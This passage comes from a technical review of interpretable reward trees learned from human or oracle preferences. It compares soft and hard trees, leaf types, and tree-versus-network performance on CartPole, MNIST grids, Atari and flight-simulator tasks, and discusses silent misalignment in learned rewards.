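The user still has to choose the depth of the tree and the rewards available to its leaves. A tree of depth 2 has three nodes and four leaves, and one of depth 4 has 15 nodes and 16 leaves. Kalra and Brown regard the range of rewards as a free choice, since rescaling a reward by a positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true of a finished reward, but the range also affects the fitting. With 25-step clips and leaves between 0 and 1, as in their Atari experiments, the returns of two clips can differ by up to 25. If the leaves lay between 0 and 0.01, the returns could differ by at most 0.25, and at temperature 1 the tree could never predict a preference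 with more than 56% confidence.

### Soft and hard output

A trained soft tree can supply rewards in two ways. The soft output is the weighted average of the rewards at all leaves. The hard output is the reward at the most probable leaf, and is the version a person can trace to a few decisions.

If a node with leaves worth 1 and 0 sends two inputs to the first leaf with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99, their soft rewards are 0.51 and 0.99, but both have a hard reward of 1. A third input with a probability of 0.49 has a soft reward of 0.49 and a hard reward of 0. Using hard rewards therefore removes the large difference between the first two inputs and exaggerates the small difference between the first and third.

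An agent can learn more from the soft version because the reward rises gradually as the agent approaches a boundary. With the distance node at *k* = 1, driving from 5 metres to 3 raises the soft reward from 0.05 to 0.27, while the hard reward stays at 0. But the slope shrinks quickly with distance, and at 50 metres the soft reward is practically flat too.

With more than one layer, the two outputs can differ greatly. Suppose the root goes left with probability 0.6. The left child splits its probability evenly between two leaves with value 1, and the right child sends 90% of its probability to one of two leaves with value 0.

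| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 |
| Left, right | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |

The soft reward is 0.60. The hard reward is 0, because the single most probable leaf is on the right, even though the root gives the left branch a higher probability. A reader who follows the more likely branch at each node ends up at a leaf worth 1 and predicts the wrong hard reward. This problem doesn't arise when every node gives one branch a probability near 1 for every input, but training doesn't guarantee such nodes.

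If an agent trains on the soft output while an engineer reads the hard rules, the rules only approximate the agent's objective. The tree then loses part of what distinguishes an intrinsically interpretable model from a post hoc explanation.

### CartPole and silent misalignment

Kalra and Brown's first experiment used CartPole, in which a cart slides along a track to keep a pole upright. The true reward was 1 for each step with the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical, and 0 otherwise. An oracle used this reward to label 2,000 pairs of trajectories from a cart that moved at random. The tree took cart position and pole angle as inputs and had three nodes and four list leaves, whose permitted rewards were 0 and 1.

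A randomly moving cart usually drops the pole long before it leaves the allowed stretch of track. The labels therefore say a lot about the angle and almost nothing about the position. (Kalra and Brown kept every run going for 200 steps, even after the pole fell, because the moment at which a run stops would have leaked the true reward.)

They then trained ten agents on each reward function, first with the cart starting near the centre and then with it starting between 2.35 and 2.45 units away, right at the limit. The table gives average scores out of 200 under the true reward.

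| Reward used in training | Start near the centre | Start at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

When the cart starts at the centre, the tree's reward appears perfect. When it started at the limit of the permitted range, the agents still learned to balance the pole but failed to stay within the range, because their reward did not account for it. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, meaning that a wrong reward still produces good behaviour in familiar conditions.

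To read the tree, they plotted each node's routing probability for every combination of position and angle. The plots showed that small angles led to a reward of 1 and that no boundary matched the limits of the track. Someone who knew that the track mattered could have spotted the omission before training any agent.

The network's reward also failed at the limit, so biased labels are enough to explain the fault. The lower score from the centre with the network's reward is weak evidence for trees, because Kalra and Brown attribute it to three of the ten agents, which seem to have forgotten what they had learned.

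The CartPole example clearly illustrates silent misalignment, but it has two limitations. First, even with perfect labels, the tree was too small to express the true rule with hard output, because three nodes give at most three straight boundaries and the rewarded region is a rectangle with four sides. Second, the tree had little advantage over the network for finding the misalignment. Any reward function with two inputs can be shown as one coloured map, and a map of the network's reward would presumably have revealed the same omission.

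### Handwritten digits as a reward

The next experiments used a grid in which each square contained a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The true reward for being in a square was the value of its digit. The reward functions were trained only on the images and on preferences between paths, which were generated from the digits' values. An agent moving across the grid went in its chosen direction 80% of the time.

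Kalra and Brown ran a version with the digits 0 and 1, one with 0 to 3 on a five-by-five grid, and one with 0 to 9 on a ten-by-ten grid. The trees had depths of 1, 2 and 4. The table gives the agents' return as a percentage of the best achievable, averaged over 100 grids for the two larger versions.

| Digits | List leaves, soft | List leaves, hard | Range leaves, soft | Range leaves, hard | Network | Random agent |
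|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 99.98 | 100 | 98.2 | 7.4 |
| 0 to 3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| 0 to 9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 7.9 |

Range leaves do far better than list leaves. In the four-digit version, the list leaves had rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 available, but two of them always gave 0 as their most probable reward and the other two always gave 3, so the tree could not treat a 1 as worth more than a 0. Kalra and Brown added a penalty to make the leaves specialise, but this made the nodes harder to read.

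They conclude that range leaves suit complicated rewards because they can take any value, but under soft output a list leaf can too. A weighted average of 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be any number between 0 and 3, so both trees can represent the same soft rewards, and the gap between 98.1% and 71.7% must come from how they train. When the only permitted rewards are 0 and 1, the two formulas are identical, yet soft list leaves scored 92.4% and soft range leaves scored 99.98%. Some of the difference between leaf types may therefore be due to the training settings or luck.

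Hard output reduces accuracy more as the task grows. With ten digits, a tree with range leaves predicted 90.8% of held-out labels correctly under soft output and 81.8% under hard output, compared with 92.4% for the network. The agents' returns fell less, from 97.3% of the best return to 92.9%. An agent can often find a good path even when the reward is wrong for some of the pictures along the way.

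### Breakout and Beam Rider

Kalra and Brown also trained trees on two Atari games, Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and Beam Rider, in which the player shoots enemy ships. They used existing preference datasets from T-REX, a reward network that Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019. The tree took a stack of four screen images as input and had three convolutional nodes and range leaves with values between 0 and 1.

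Some leaves were unreachable. In Breakout, both lower nodes sent every screen left, so the tree used only two of its four leaves. One leaf of the Beam Rider tree was also unreachable. This probably happens because a leaf's share of each gradient update is proportional to the probability of reaching it. Once a node sends nearly everything left, its right leaf receives almost no correction and has little chance to become useful.

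Kalra and Brown retrained both trees with a penalty on unbalanced nodes. If α is the average share of inputs that a node sends left, the penalty is proportional to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha)$$

This equals 0.69 for an even division and 1.97 when only 2% of inputs go left. The penalty can revive dead leaves, but it works against any node that picks out a rare event, such as the moment when the ball hits a brick. A node can also minimize the penalty without learning anything, by sending every screen left or right with equal probability.

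They trained ten agents on each reward function and evaluated each agent for 100 games. The table shows the mean score and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results to limit the influence of a few extreme runs.

| Reward used in training | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
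| Tree, hard | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX network | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

One tree has a higher mean score than T-REX in Breakout, but its standard deviation is 130.9 and its interquartile mean is well below T-REX's, so a few exceptional runs account for the lead. T-REX has a higher interquartile mean than any of the trees in both games. The penalty roughly doubled the soft tree's interquartile mean in Breakout and cut it by two thirds in Beam Rider, so it is not obvious when to use it.

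The Atari results vary too much to settle whether soft or hard output is better. Kalra and Brown conclude that soft output performs best, and suspect that hard rewards are too sparse for an agent to learn from. The best tree in each game did use soft output, but in the four direct comparisons with hard output, soft output did better in only two by mean and three by interquartile mean.

To interpret the trees, Kalra and Brown sorted screens by their probability of going left at each node and looked at the screens at each end of the ranking. In Breakout, the root separated screens with many missing bricks from screens with few, and the tree gave higher rewards when more bricks were missing. They found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what scores points. They describe this as another silent misalignment, since an agent rewarded for missing bricks will usually break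 them. The tree would also reward an agent for doing nothing in a game that started with half the wall missing.

In Beam Rider, one node sent screens where the player was about to hit an enemy to a leaf worth 1, and screens where the enemy had just exploded to a leaf worth 0. An explosion produces a yellow flash. Kalra and Brown found that losing a life also makes the screen flash yellow, and suggest that the tree had confused the two. (With only one value per pixel in each frame, the tree presumably receives brightness and not colour, though that would make the two flashes no easier to tell apart.)

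The agents then moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. This fault is obvious from watching them play, so Kalra and Brown can claim only that the tree let them see the problem earlier. Agents trained on T-REX did the same thing, but there they had no way to see the problem in the network beforehand. They did not test whether the flash caused the behaviour, for example by removing it from the images and checking how the reward changed. Since the T-REX agents behaved the same way, something else in the shared data may have caused it.

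### How readable is a node that takes an image?

An axis-aligned split can be read directly as a rule, such as "altitude below 50", but when a node takes an image as input, someone has to work out what the node responds to and describe it in words.

For the digits, Kalra and Brown drew heatmaps of the nodes by switching on one pixel at a time in a blank image and recording the change in each node's routing probability. In the tree for 0 to 3, the heatmaps suggested that the root separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s using pixels in the lower centre. One child then told 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1, and the other told 0s from 3s by the left curve of the 0 and the middle point of the 3. A second tree, trained directly on the digits' values, had similar heatmaps, so learning from preferences, which give weaker information, did not make the nodes visibly harder to read.

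These heatmaps are quite trustworthy because the node for digits is a weighted sum of pixels. Switching on one pixel reveals its weight, so the full map is essentially a picture of the rule. It is still hard to predict what a rule with 784 weights will do with a particular handwritten digit. Sorted examples help with this, and they showed that curved 2s could go to the same child as 0s and 3s, which the simplified description above leaves out.

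Neither method works as well for Atari. A filter in the convolutional node has 196 weights, and its output passes through roughly 1,500 more. The effect of one pixel depends on its neighbours, so a map made from single pixels on a blank screen would miss the effects of pixel combinations. Kalra and Brown relied on sorted screens instead, partly because earlier heatmaps for Atari rewards had given mixed results.

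The first and last screens in a sorted list show what a node treats as opposite extremes, but not where the boundary lies or how the node handles ordinary screens, which matter a great deal under hard output. Two screens also differ in many ways at once. A Breakout screen with more bricks missing also comes from later in the game and probably displays a higher score, so viewers who describe the difference as "more bricks missing" are choosing one of several descriptions that fit. Kalra and Brown interpreted the Atari trees themselves, and they report no study of whether other people would reach the same interpretations.

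Deeper trees are harder to interpret. Kalra and Brown could describe some trends in the 15 nodes of the tree for ten digits, such as a root that separates upright shapes from round ones, but they admit that it is hard to say exactly how the tree routes its inputs.

A soft tree on images is therefore less interpretable than a tree of single-feature tests. It does break the reward into a few decisions that a person can investigate one at a time, and three nodes are easier to check for faults than a deep network. But each decision is itself a small black box. Examining it takes the same kinds of tools that researchers use on deep networks, and any hypothesis that comes from them still has to be checked.

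### One feature or many

Kalra and Brown object to axis-aligned reward trees because the trees need hand-designed features and because fitting them takes a complex series of stages instead of one optimisation. Bewley and colleagues rejected gradient-trained trees because multi-feature rules are "far harder to interpret" in high dimensions. They were referring to older work on such trees and did not discuss Kalra and Brown's.

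Kalra and Brown's objection to hand-made features is strong for images. Thresholds on single pixels could not recognise a 3, and their tree learned to detect vertical strokes without an engineer defining them. But they overstate the work involved when they write that Bewley and colleagues' method requires hand-made features for each node, because the algorithm picks each split's feature from a single list of 30. Kalra and Brown's CartPole tree also depended on a person's choice of inputs, since it received position and angle but not the speeds that the simulator provides.

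Kalra and Brown's complaint about complexity is more about building the tree than reading it. Whether a tree is trained in several stages or with a single loss does not determine how easy it is to understand. Gradient training also has complications. Kalra and Brown had to choose the depth, the type of leaf, the permitted rewards, the type of node and whether to penalise imbalance, and several of the options they tried worked badly.

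Oblique splits are hard to interpret. With the aircraft features, a pilot would struggle to interpret a split on a weighted sum of altitude, roll, thrust and 27 other quantities. If a tree has 19 splits and each uses one feature, a reader has 19 features and 19 thresholds to consider. If each split uses all 30 features, there are 570 weights, and the meaning of a weight depends on the units of its feature and on how that feature varies with the others.

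Oblique splits are sometimes simpler, though, because one slanted boundary can replace several axis-aligned splits. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), which uses oblique trees to plan bridge maintenance, considers both oblique and axis-aligned trees easy to inspect when they are shallow. However, its example has two features, and the claim is much less convincing for a tree with thirty.

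Neither group compared the two methods directly. Kalra and Brown compared their trees with networks, random agents and the true reward, while Bewley and colleagues compared theirs with networks and an earlier version of their algorithm. For now, the sensible choice depends on the input. Single-feature splits keep the rules readable if people can name the quantities that matter, but if the input is an image and those quantities haven't been listed, a soft tree is at least possible.

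### Gradient descent with one feature per split

Newer work has superseded the view, shared by both sides, that gradient training is incompatible with single-feature splits. A single-feature (axis-aligned) split is an oblique split in which all but one of the weights are zero. The difficulty is getting gradient descent to reach such weights and replacing the soft decision with a hard one.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents GradTree, which trains hard, axis-aligned trees and adjusts all their splits and leaves jointly. With a straight-through operator, each node gives a definite yes or no during prediction, but the algorithm treats this abrupt step as smooth when computing corrections, so the threshold receives a usable gradient. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) uses GradTree to train policies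 by ordinary reinforcement learning, and argues that no information is lost because no conversion to a separate tree is needed afterwards.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) points out that in GradTree, and in a similar 2022 method called ICCT, the final hard tree differs slightly from the one that gradient descent optimises. For trees that predict numbers, it proposes sending each input down several paths at first and gradually reducing them to one. That would address the gap between soft and hard output, but the splits are still oblique.

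*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) keeps the soft tree and adds a penalty that pushes each node towards using few features. Its evidence from reinforcement learning comes from two training runs with different random seeds, and it leaves a proper statistical evaluation to future work. The need for hand-made features may also shrink. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that process both images and text to remove the manual feature engineering that earlier tree methods required. If such features are reliable, a node could test a single feature of a game screen, such as "distance from ball to paddle".

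These methods train policies or general predictors, and nobody seems to have used them to fit a reward tree to preference labels yet. This should be straightforward in principle. The Bradley–Terry loss is differentiable and the return is only a sum of the tree's outputs, so a tree like GradTree could replace Kalra and Brown's soft tree without other changes to the training. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that starts from a single leaf and grows the tree with standard regression-tree techniques to reduce any differentiable loss. Either method could give a reward tree with rules like "altitude below 50" that was fitted to the labels in one optimisation. The tree would still learn from the same labels, so in CartPole it would probably also ignore the edge of the track.

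## How much performance a tree gives up against a network

A tree with single-feature splits assigns a constant reward within each leaf. It can therefore match a threshold on a single feature exactly, but it can only approximate a slope in steps, and a close approximation takes many leaves.

### The price of a slope

Suppose the true reward is the average of *k* features that each run from 0 to 1, and we want a tree that stays within 0.05 of it everywhere, or 5% of its range. A leaf has only one reward, so the average can vary by at most 0.1 inside the leaf's box. If the box has sides *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the average varies by (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₖ)/*k* between the lowest corner and the highest, so the mean side length is at most 0.1. For a given mean, a box has the largest volume when its sides are equal, so no leaf can have a volume above 0.1ᵏ. Together the leaves have to fill a volume of 1, so their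 number *L* must satisfy

$$L \ge \frac{1}{0.1^k} = 10^k$$

The minimum is 10 leaves for one feature, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. A regular grid of boxes with sides of 0.1 achieves it.

By the same argument, a tree small enough to read, with 20 leaves, has a largest error of at least 2.5% of the range for one feature, 11% for two and 18% for three. A tree needs fewer leaves when the weights are unequal. If two features carry 48% of the weight each and a third carries 4%, the tree can leave out the third and needs only 256 leaves.

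More leaves also need more data. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a version of this for ordinary regression, where the data contain noisy values of the function itself. If the function is a sum of smooth effects, one for each of *s* features, a tree's expected squared error cannot fall faster than *n*^(−2/(*s*+2)) as the number of data points *n* grows. This holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. Dividing that bound by ten takes about 316 times as much data with three features and 100,000 times as much with eight. For the best methods designed for such sums, the factor is about 32 in both cases, once the dataset is large.

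Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging within leaves, not to greedy splitting. Each leaf's value is estimated only from its own data, so evidence about the effect of distance in one leaf doesn't improve the estimate in the next. Reward trees average in the same way. The theorem does not cover them directly, because preference labels don't give the reward of a single step and the theorem assumes separate data for choosing the splits and setting the leaf values. But it suggests that a better search for splits would not let reward trees fit slopes efficiently.

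### Why an agent may need much less accuracy

The leaf count is for a tree that is accurate everywhere, but an agent only needs a reward that favours the right actions. Suppose the car starts up to 100 metres from its goal and the true reward is minus the distance. A tree with ten leaves, each 10 metres wide, can be wrong by up to 5 metres. If the car covers 2 metres per step and the agent plans ten steps ahead, driving towards the goal always reaches a better leaf within five steps, so the agent heads the right way. The exception is the last leaf, where the car gets the same reward for stopping 9 metres short as for reaching the goal. Adding a split at 1 metre mostly fixes this.

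The agent's performance depends on where the tree's boundaries are. They have to be close enough together for the agent to find the next one, and closest together near the states where it should end up. Large parts of the feature space may need no detail. An agent that has learned to fly level rarely visits steep bank angles, so it hardly matters how precisely the tree scores distance there. Errors in the rewards for individual steps also partly cancel when those rewards are summed into a return.

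None of this guarantees good behaviour. If one leaf covered everything from 30 to 100 metres, an agent at 60 metres that could see only 20 metres ahead would find that all its plans earned the same reward. Whether fitted trees put their boundaries in useful places is a question for experiments. (The soft trees that Kalra and Brown trained can slope between leaves, though usually at the price of rules that mix several features.)

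### Three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with networks on three tasks in a simple flight simulator. The agent flies one jet, with a second jet as a reference. Oracles supplied all the labels, each with its own true reward function.

In Follow, the reference jet flies straight and level in the direction opposite to the agent's initial one, so the agent has to turn around and join it. The true reward is

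$$R = -(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{up error})$$

where closing speed is negative when the jets are getting closer, and up error is the angle between the upward axes of the two jets.

In Chase, the reference jet moves erratically and the agent has to stay behind it. The true reward penalizes the agent for straying from a distance of 20 and for dropping below an altitude of 50. It also subtracts ten times the angle between the agent's nose and the reference jet, and five times the roll angle.

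In Land, the reference jet only marks the ideal landing position on a runway. The true reward has 15 terms over 13 features. Eleven terms are proportional to a quantity such as thrust or heading error, and the other four are fixed penalties, such as 2 points for each step on which the aircraft climbs.

Follow and Chase flights last 20 steps of about a second each, and a landing lasts at most 25 steps. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours adjusting the three formulas until they produced sensible flying, and say that many other choices would have been equally reasonable.

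Each run of the main experiment used 1,000 labels from an error-free oracle, spread over 200 flights, and Bewley and colleagues repeated every run ten times. They tested the tree and the network with the same 30 features, the same agent and the same method of choosing pairs. The network had three layers of 256 units and took 100 training steps after every flight, each on a batch of 32 labels. If all three layers are hidden layers, it has about 140,000 adjustable weights, while a tree with 20 leaves has 19 splits, each with a feature and a threshold, and 20 rewards.

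### A planning agent

The agent used PETS, a planning algorithm that Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018. PETS learns to predict how the world responds to actions, here with five neural networks. To choose an action, the agent draws 20 random sequences of ten future actions, predicts where each would take the aircraft, and scores the predicted steps with the current reward model. It keeps the best five sequences, draws 20 new ones closer to those, and does this ten times in all. Then it carries out the first action and plans again.

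PETS is attractive for reward learning because it separates predicting what will happen from evaluating how desirable it is. When new labels change the tree, the aircraft still flies the same way, so the agent can use the new reward immediately. The alternative, soft actor-critic (SAC), learns by trial and error which actions lead to high returns, so a change in the reward makes some of that learning obsolete.

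The 2022 paper by Bewley and colleagues compares the two on Follow, where trial and error (SAC) took about 50,000 flights and planning (PETS) took 200. The 200 flights exclude the 100,000 steps of random flying, equivalent to 5,000 flights of 20 steps, on which Bewley and colleagues first trained PETS's prediction networks. With those included, PETS needed roughly a tenth as many flights as SAC. The figure of 200 is still the relevant one for a human evaluator, since the random flying needs no labels and can take place before the evaluator arrives.

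The choice of agent may also affect the comparison between trees and networks. A planner like PETS, which samples action sequences and ranks them, can handle a reward that jumps at a threshold, and planning ten steps ahead helps it get past regions where the reward is flat. In the SAC runs, trees fitted with the older variance criterion seemed to do best when training was short and worst when it was long. Bewley and colleagues did not have time to check whether this held on other tasks, so the results below are specific to PETS.

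### The oracle regret ratio

The headline measure is the oracle regret ratio, the performance lost by training on a learned reward, as a fraction of the loss from acting at random. If *G* is an agent's typical return under the true reward function,

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

where the subscripts show whether the agent used the true reward, used the learned reward or acted at random. Suppose the three returns are −100, −112 and −200. The learned reward costs 12 points, acting at random costs 100, and the ratio is 0.12. A ratio of 0 means no loss, and a ratio of 1 means the learned reward was no better than chance.

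The ratio depends heavily on how badly the random agent scores. If that agent scored −1,300 instead of −200, the same loss of 12 points would give a ratio of 0.01. A ratio of 0.05 on one task may therefore be a more serious loss than 0.12 on another.

The 2022 paper defines the ratio by median returns and the 2023 paper by average returns, but their results are identical, so "average" may be a loose word for the median. If so, the ratio would not reflect rare disasters, because the median return would barely change if one flight in a hundred dropped below the safe altitude.

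### What switching to a tree cost

The table gives the median ratio over the ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets. The 0-1 trees choose splits that leave the fewest labels wrong, and the variance trees use the original criterion.

| Task | Network | 0-1 tree | Variance tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
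| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The network has the best median on every task, and the 0-1 tree comes second. On Chase and Land, the 0-1 tree loses 4% to 5% of the difference between a good pilot and a random one, which many people would accept in exchange for a reward function they can read. The 12% loss on Follow is harder to accept, especially since the true reward there is a weighted sum of three features. All the trees had the same penalty per leaf, and Bewley and colleagues think tuning it for each task might improve the results.

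A negative ratio means that the agent earned more true reward when it trained on the learned reward than when it trained on the true one. A perfect agent could never do this, but PETS examines a limited number of plans and looks only ten steps ahead. In Chase, a learned reward that also favours closing the gap can steer the agent towards states whose benefit comes more than ten steps later. Bewley and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Chance could also contribute, because the ten repeats presumably share one estimate of the score under the true reward. If that estimate was slightly low, all ten ratios would be too low.

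Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 flights for the best repeat of each type on each task. They judged the network's flights almost indistinguishable from those of an agent using the true reward, and the 0-1 tree's flights nearly as good. On Follow, the 0-1 tree's agent made a single banked turn and levelled out, much as the network's agent did. On Chase, it dropped below the safe altitude in eight of the 500 flights. On Land, it descended gradually with its pitch usually near zero, but its roll varied more than under the true reward. The agents with variance trees made more obvious mistakes, such as sometimes never reaching the other jet in Follow.

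These flights flatter every method, because Bewley and colleagues selected the best of ten repeats using the true reward. Someone working with real pilots has no true reward to select by and might end up with a typical repeat or a bad one. (The 2022 paper also gives the Follow tree in these plots a ratio of 0.158, which according to its own table belongs to the best variance tree. The 2023 paper leaves the number out.)

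### Better predictions, worse agents

On Follow and Land, the 0-1 trees predicted more of the oracle's labels correctly than the networks, but agents trained on the trees' rewards performed worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing preferences is not quite the same problem as producing a good agent.

This comparison uses the same labels that the models were fitted to. The tree's algorithm searches for splits that let it predict more of those labels correctly, whereas the network minimises the negative log-likelihood, so the tree has an advantage on this measure that may not extend to new flights.

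Bewley and colleagues also tested the models on separate flights. For each task, they generated 200 flights with agents that used the true reward but planned with varying amounts of care, so the flights ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. They then ranked the flights by true return and by predicted return, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, τ = 0.8 means that the model orders 90% of pairs correctly. The 0-1 trees generally beat the variance trees on this test, and the networks were sometimes slightly better than the 0-1 trees and sometimes no better. The trees' lead on the fitted labels did not generally hold on new flights.

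Second, the labels compare whole flights, many of which differ a lot, while PETS has to choose between plans that differ only slightly. If all 20 candidate plans stay inside one leaf, they earn the same reward and the agent chooses among them arbitrarily. A network would usually score them slightly differently. A tree can therefore rank flights well and still give the agent too little guidance within a flight. Bewley and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the result on Follow, where the true reward changes with every small improvement in distance.

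The 2022 paper gives further evidence that a learned reward's closeness to the true reward only imperfectly predicts how well the agent performs. For each task, Bewley and colleagues mapped all 30 learned rewards and the true one by how similarly they ranked the test flights. Rewards further from the true one tended to produce worse agents, but there were exceptions.

### Fewer labels and worse labels

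People give fewer labels than an oracle and make more mistakes, so Bewley and colleagues varied the number of labels and the error rate, with five repeats for each setting. In this experiment, they compared networks only with 0-1 trees.

Cutting the labels from 1,000 to 250, or the flights from 200 to 50, caused no major drop in performance for either kind of model. Going above 1,000 labels or 200 flights brought little improvement. This is encouraging for work with people, since 250 labels would take less than half an hour at the pace Bewley and Lecue estimated.

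To simulate mistakes, Bewley and colleagues raised the temperature in the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the oracle err most often on close comparisons. Performance held up until about 20% of the labels were wrong. They measured this error rate on separate test flights, so the rate among the labels used for fitting may have been different. They also tested an oracle that gave earlier steps exponentially less weight, like a person who judges a flight mostly by how it ends. Performance also held up well for both kinds of model in this test.

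This result is much more optimistic than that of Tien and colleagues, whose agents got sharply worse when fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Bewley and colleagues collected labels online, so later labels could correct an early mistake, and engineers had chosen their 30 features with these tasks in mind. Tien and colleagues mostly used fixed recordings, and some of their features were misleading. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so a new task may not tolerate 20% errors.

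Random errors in the labels are also easier to tolerate than an evaluator's consistent habits. Random errors tend to cancel out as more labels are added, but a rule based on a habit only looks better supported.

Bewley and colleagues report that the gap between trees and networks tended to shrink as conditions got harder, except in the ranking of test flights when the oracle made mistakes. They conclude that trees may be slightly more robust. This is plausible, since averaging over a leaf smooths out individual errors. But some shrinkage is inevitable, because both models would be equally useless if the labels carried no information. The network still performed better in most of the settings they tested.

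### Does the gap close as the reward becomes less linear?

The 0-1 tree's median ratio exceeds the network's by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. The true reward is linear for Follow and has progressively more terms and jumps for Chase and Land. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear. They say in the body of the 2023 paper that this needs further experiments, but they state it as a finding in the conclusion.

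Three tasks are very little evidence. Three gaps would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the suggestion came after the results. The tasks also differ in many other ways, including their length and the number of relevant features. A very bad random agent makes every ratio on its task smaller, and in Chase an agent can lose 100 points on every step below the safe altitude.

The gap between trees and networks in correlation with the true reward also narrows from Follow to Land, and the random agent cannot account for that. The narrowing comes partly from the trees getting better and partly from the networks getting worse.

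Land may not be less linear than Chase. Eleven of Land's 15 terms are linear, whereas Chase has a distance term that peaks at 20 and a penalty large enough to dominate the other terms. Land is more complex mainly because it has more terms, and by the leaf-count argument a long sum of linear terms should be the worst case for a tree. The gap between tree and network may be small on Land because the agent did not need an accurate sum to land. A cleaner test would keep one task and gradually replace the linear terms in its true reward with thresholds.

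Some later evidence from another field is consistent with this. *DT-PBO* (2025) fits trees to pairwise comparisons to find a person's favorite option with as few questions as possible. It compares them with Gaussian processes, statistical models that usually assume nearby options have similar values. The eight test functions had two to six inputs, and a program answered the questions. The tree did worse than the Gaussian process on two smooth functions, about as well on three, and better on the other three, which were moderately or very rugged. It also did poorly on smooth functions with more than seven inputs, as expected from the leaf count.

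This is only indirect support for the idea that trees suit irregular objectives. Neural networks assume smoothness less strongly than the Gaussian processes in these tests did. *DT-PBO* also places each option in a single leaf, so it does not have to infer which of 20 steps made a flight better.

### Other readable models

The aircraft experiments unfortunately have no linear baseline. The true reward for Follow is a weighted sum of three of the 30 features, so a linear reward could have reproduced it exactly and would have been easier to read than a tree with 20 leaves. If a linear reward had matched the network on Follow, it would have made sense to use a tree only where a linear reward fails.

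An additive model, another natural candidate, gives each feature its own curve or staircase and adds up the results. For an equally weighted sum of three features, three staircases with ten steps each stay within 5% of the range, using 30 steps in total instead of 1,000 leaves. A person could read them as three short tables. But an additive model cannot express interactions, such as heading error mattering only when the car is far from the goal. Bewley and colleagues did not test additive models or combinations of many small trees.

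Some evidence on human preferences comes from outside reinforcement learning. *DT-PBO* converted people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi into pairwise comparisons. On held-out data, the tree was right 88.8% of the time and a Gaussian process 89.5%. The loss is very small, but comparisons taken from a ranking never contradict one another, whereas labels that people give one pair at a time can.

A second test on human judgements used clinical experts' comparisons of patients' messages by urgency. A tree that used features extracted by a language model predicted 69.9% of held-out comparisons, against 65.0% for the same language model judging the messages directly. However, the tree had trained on similar comparisons and the language model had not. In earlier work by Joseph Gatto and colleagues, a language model trained for the task reached about 73%.

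For text, other researchers have built readable reward models without trees. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) bases the reward on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, and chooses which concept labels to request so that people do not have to annotate every response. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and lets people adjust the weight of each one. The paper reports better results than conventional reward models on a range of tasks, so readable models do not always perform worse. But these features are outputs of a network, so someone has to check that each one corresponds to its label, which is hardly necessary for features like altitude or roll.

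## Reading, tracing and checking a fitted reward tree

Using a reward tree reduces performance but gives people a reward function they can inspect. Bewley and colleagues demonstrated this on a 17-leaf tree for Chase, the task in which the agent's jet has to stay behind an erratic one without dropping below an altitude of 50. This was the best of their ten Chase trees, so the other nine may be less tidy. Because an oracle supplied the labels, the true reward function was known, and they printed it below the tree for comparison.

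### Reading the whole tree

The comparison goes term by term.

| Term in the true reward | Counterpart in the tree |
|---|---|
| Subtracts 100 below an altitude of 50 | A split at 50, with low reward below it |
| Subtracts the difference between the distance and 20 | Splits on distance, none lower than 43.3 |
| Penalises the angle between the jet's nose and the other jet | Higher reward for smaller angles |
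| Penalises roll | Splits on roll, broadly in the right direction |
| None | Lower reward when the gap between the jets is growing |

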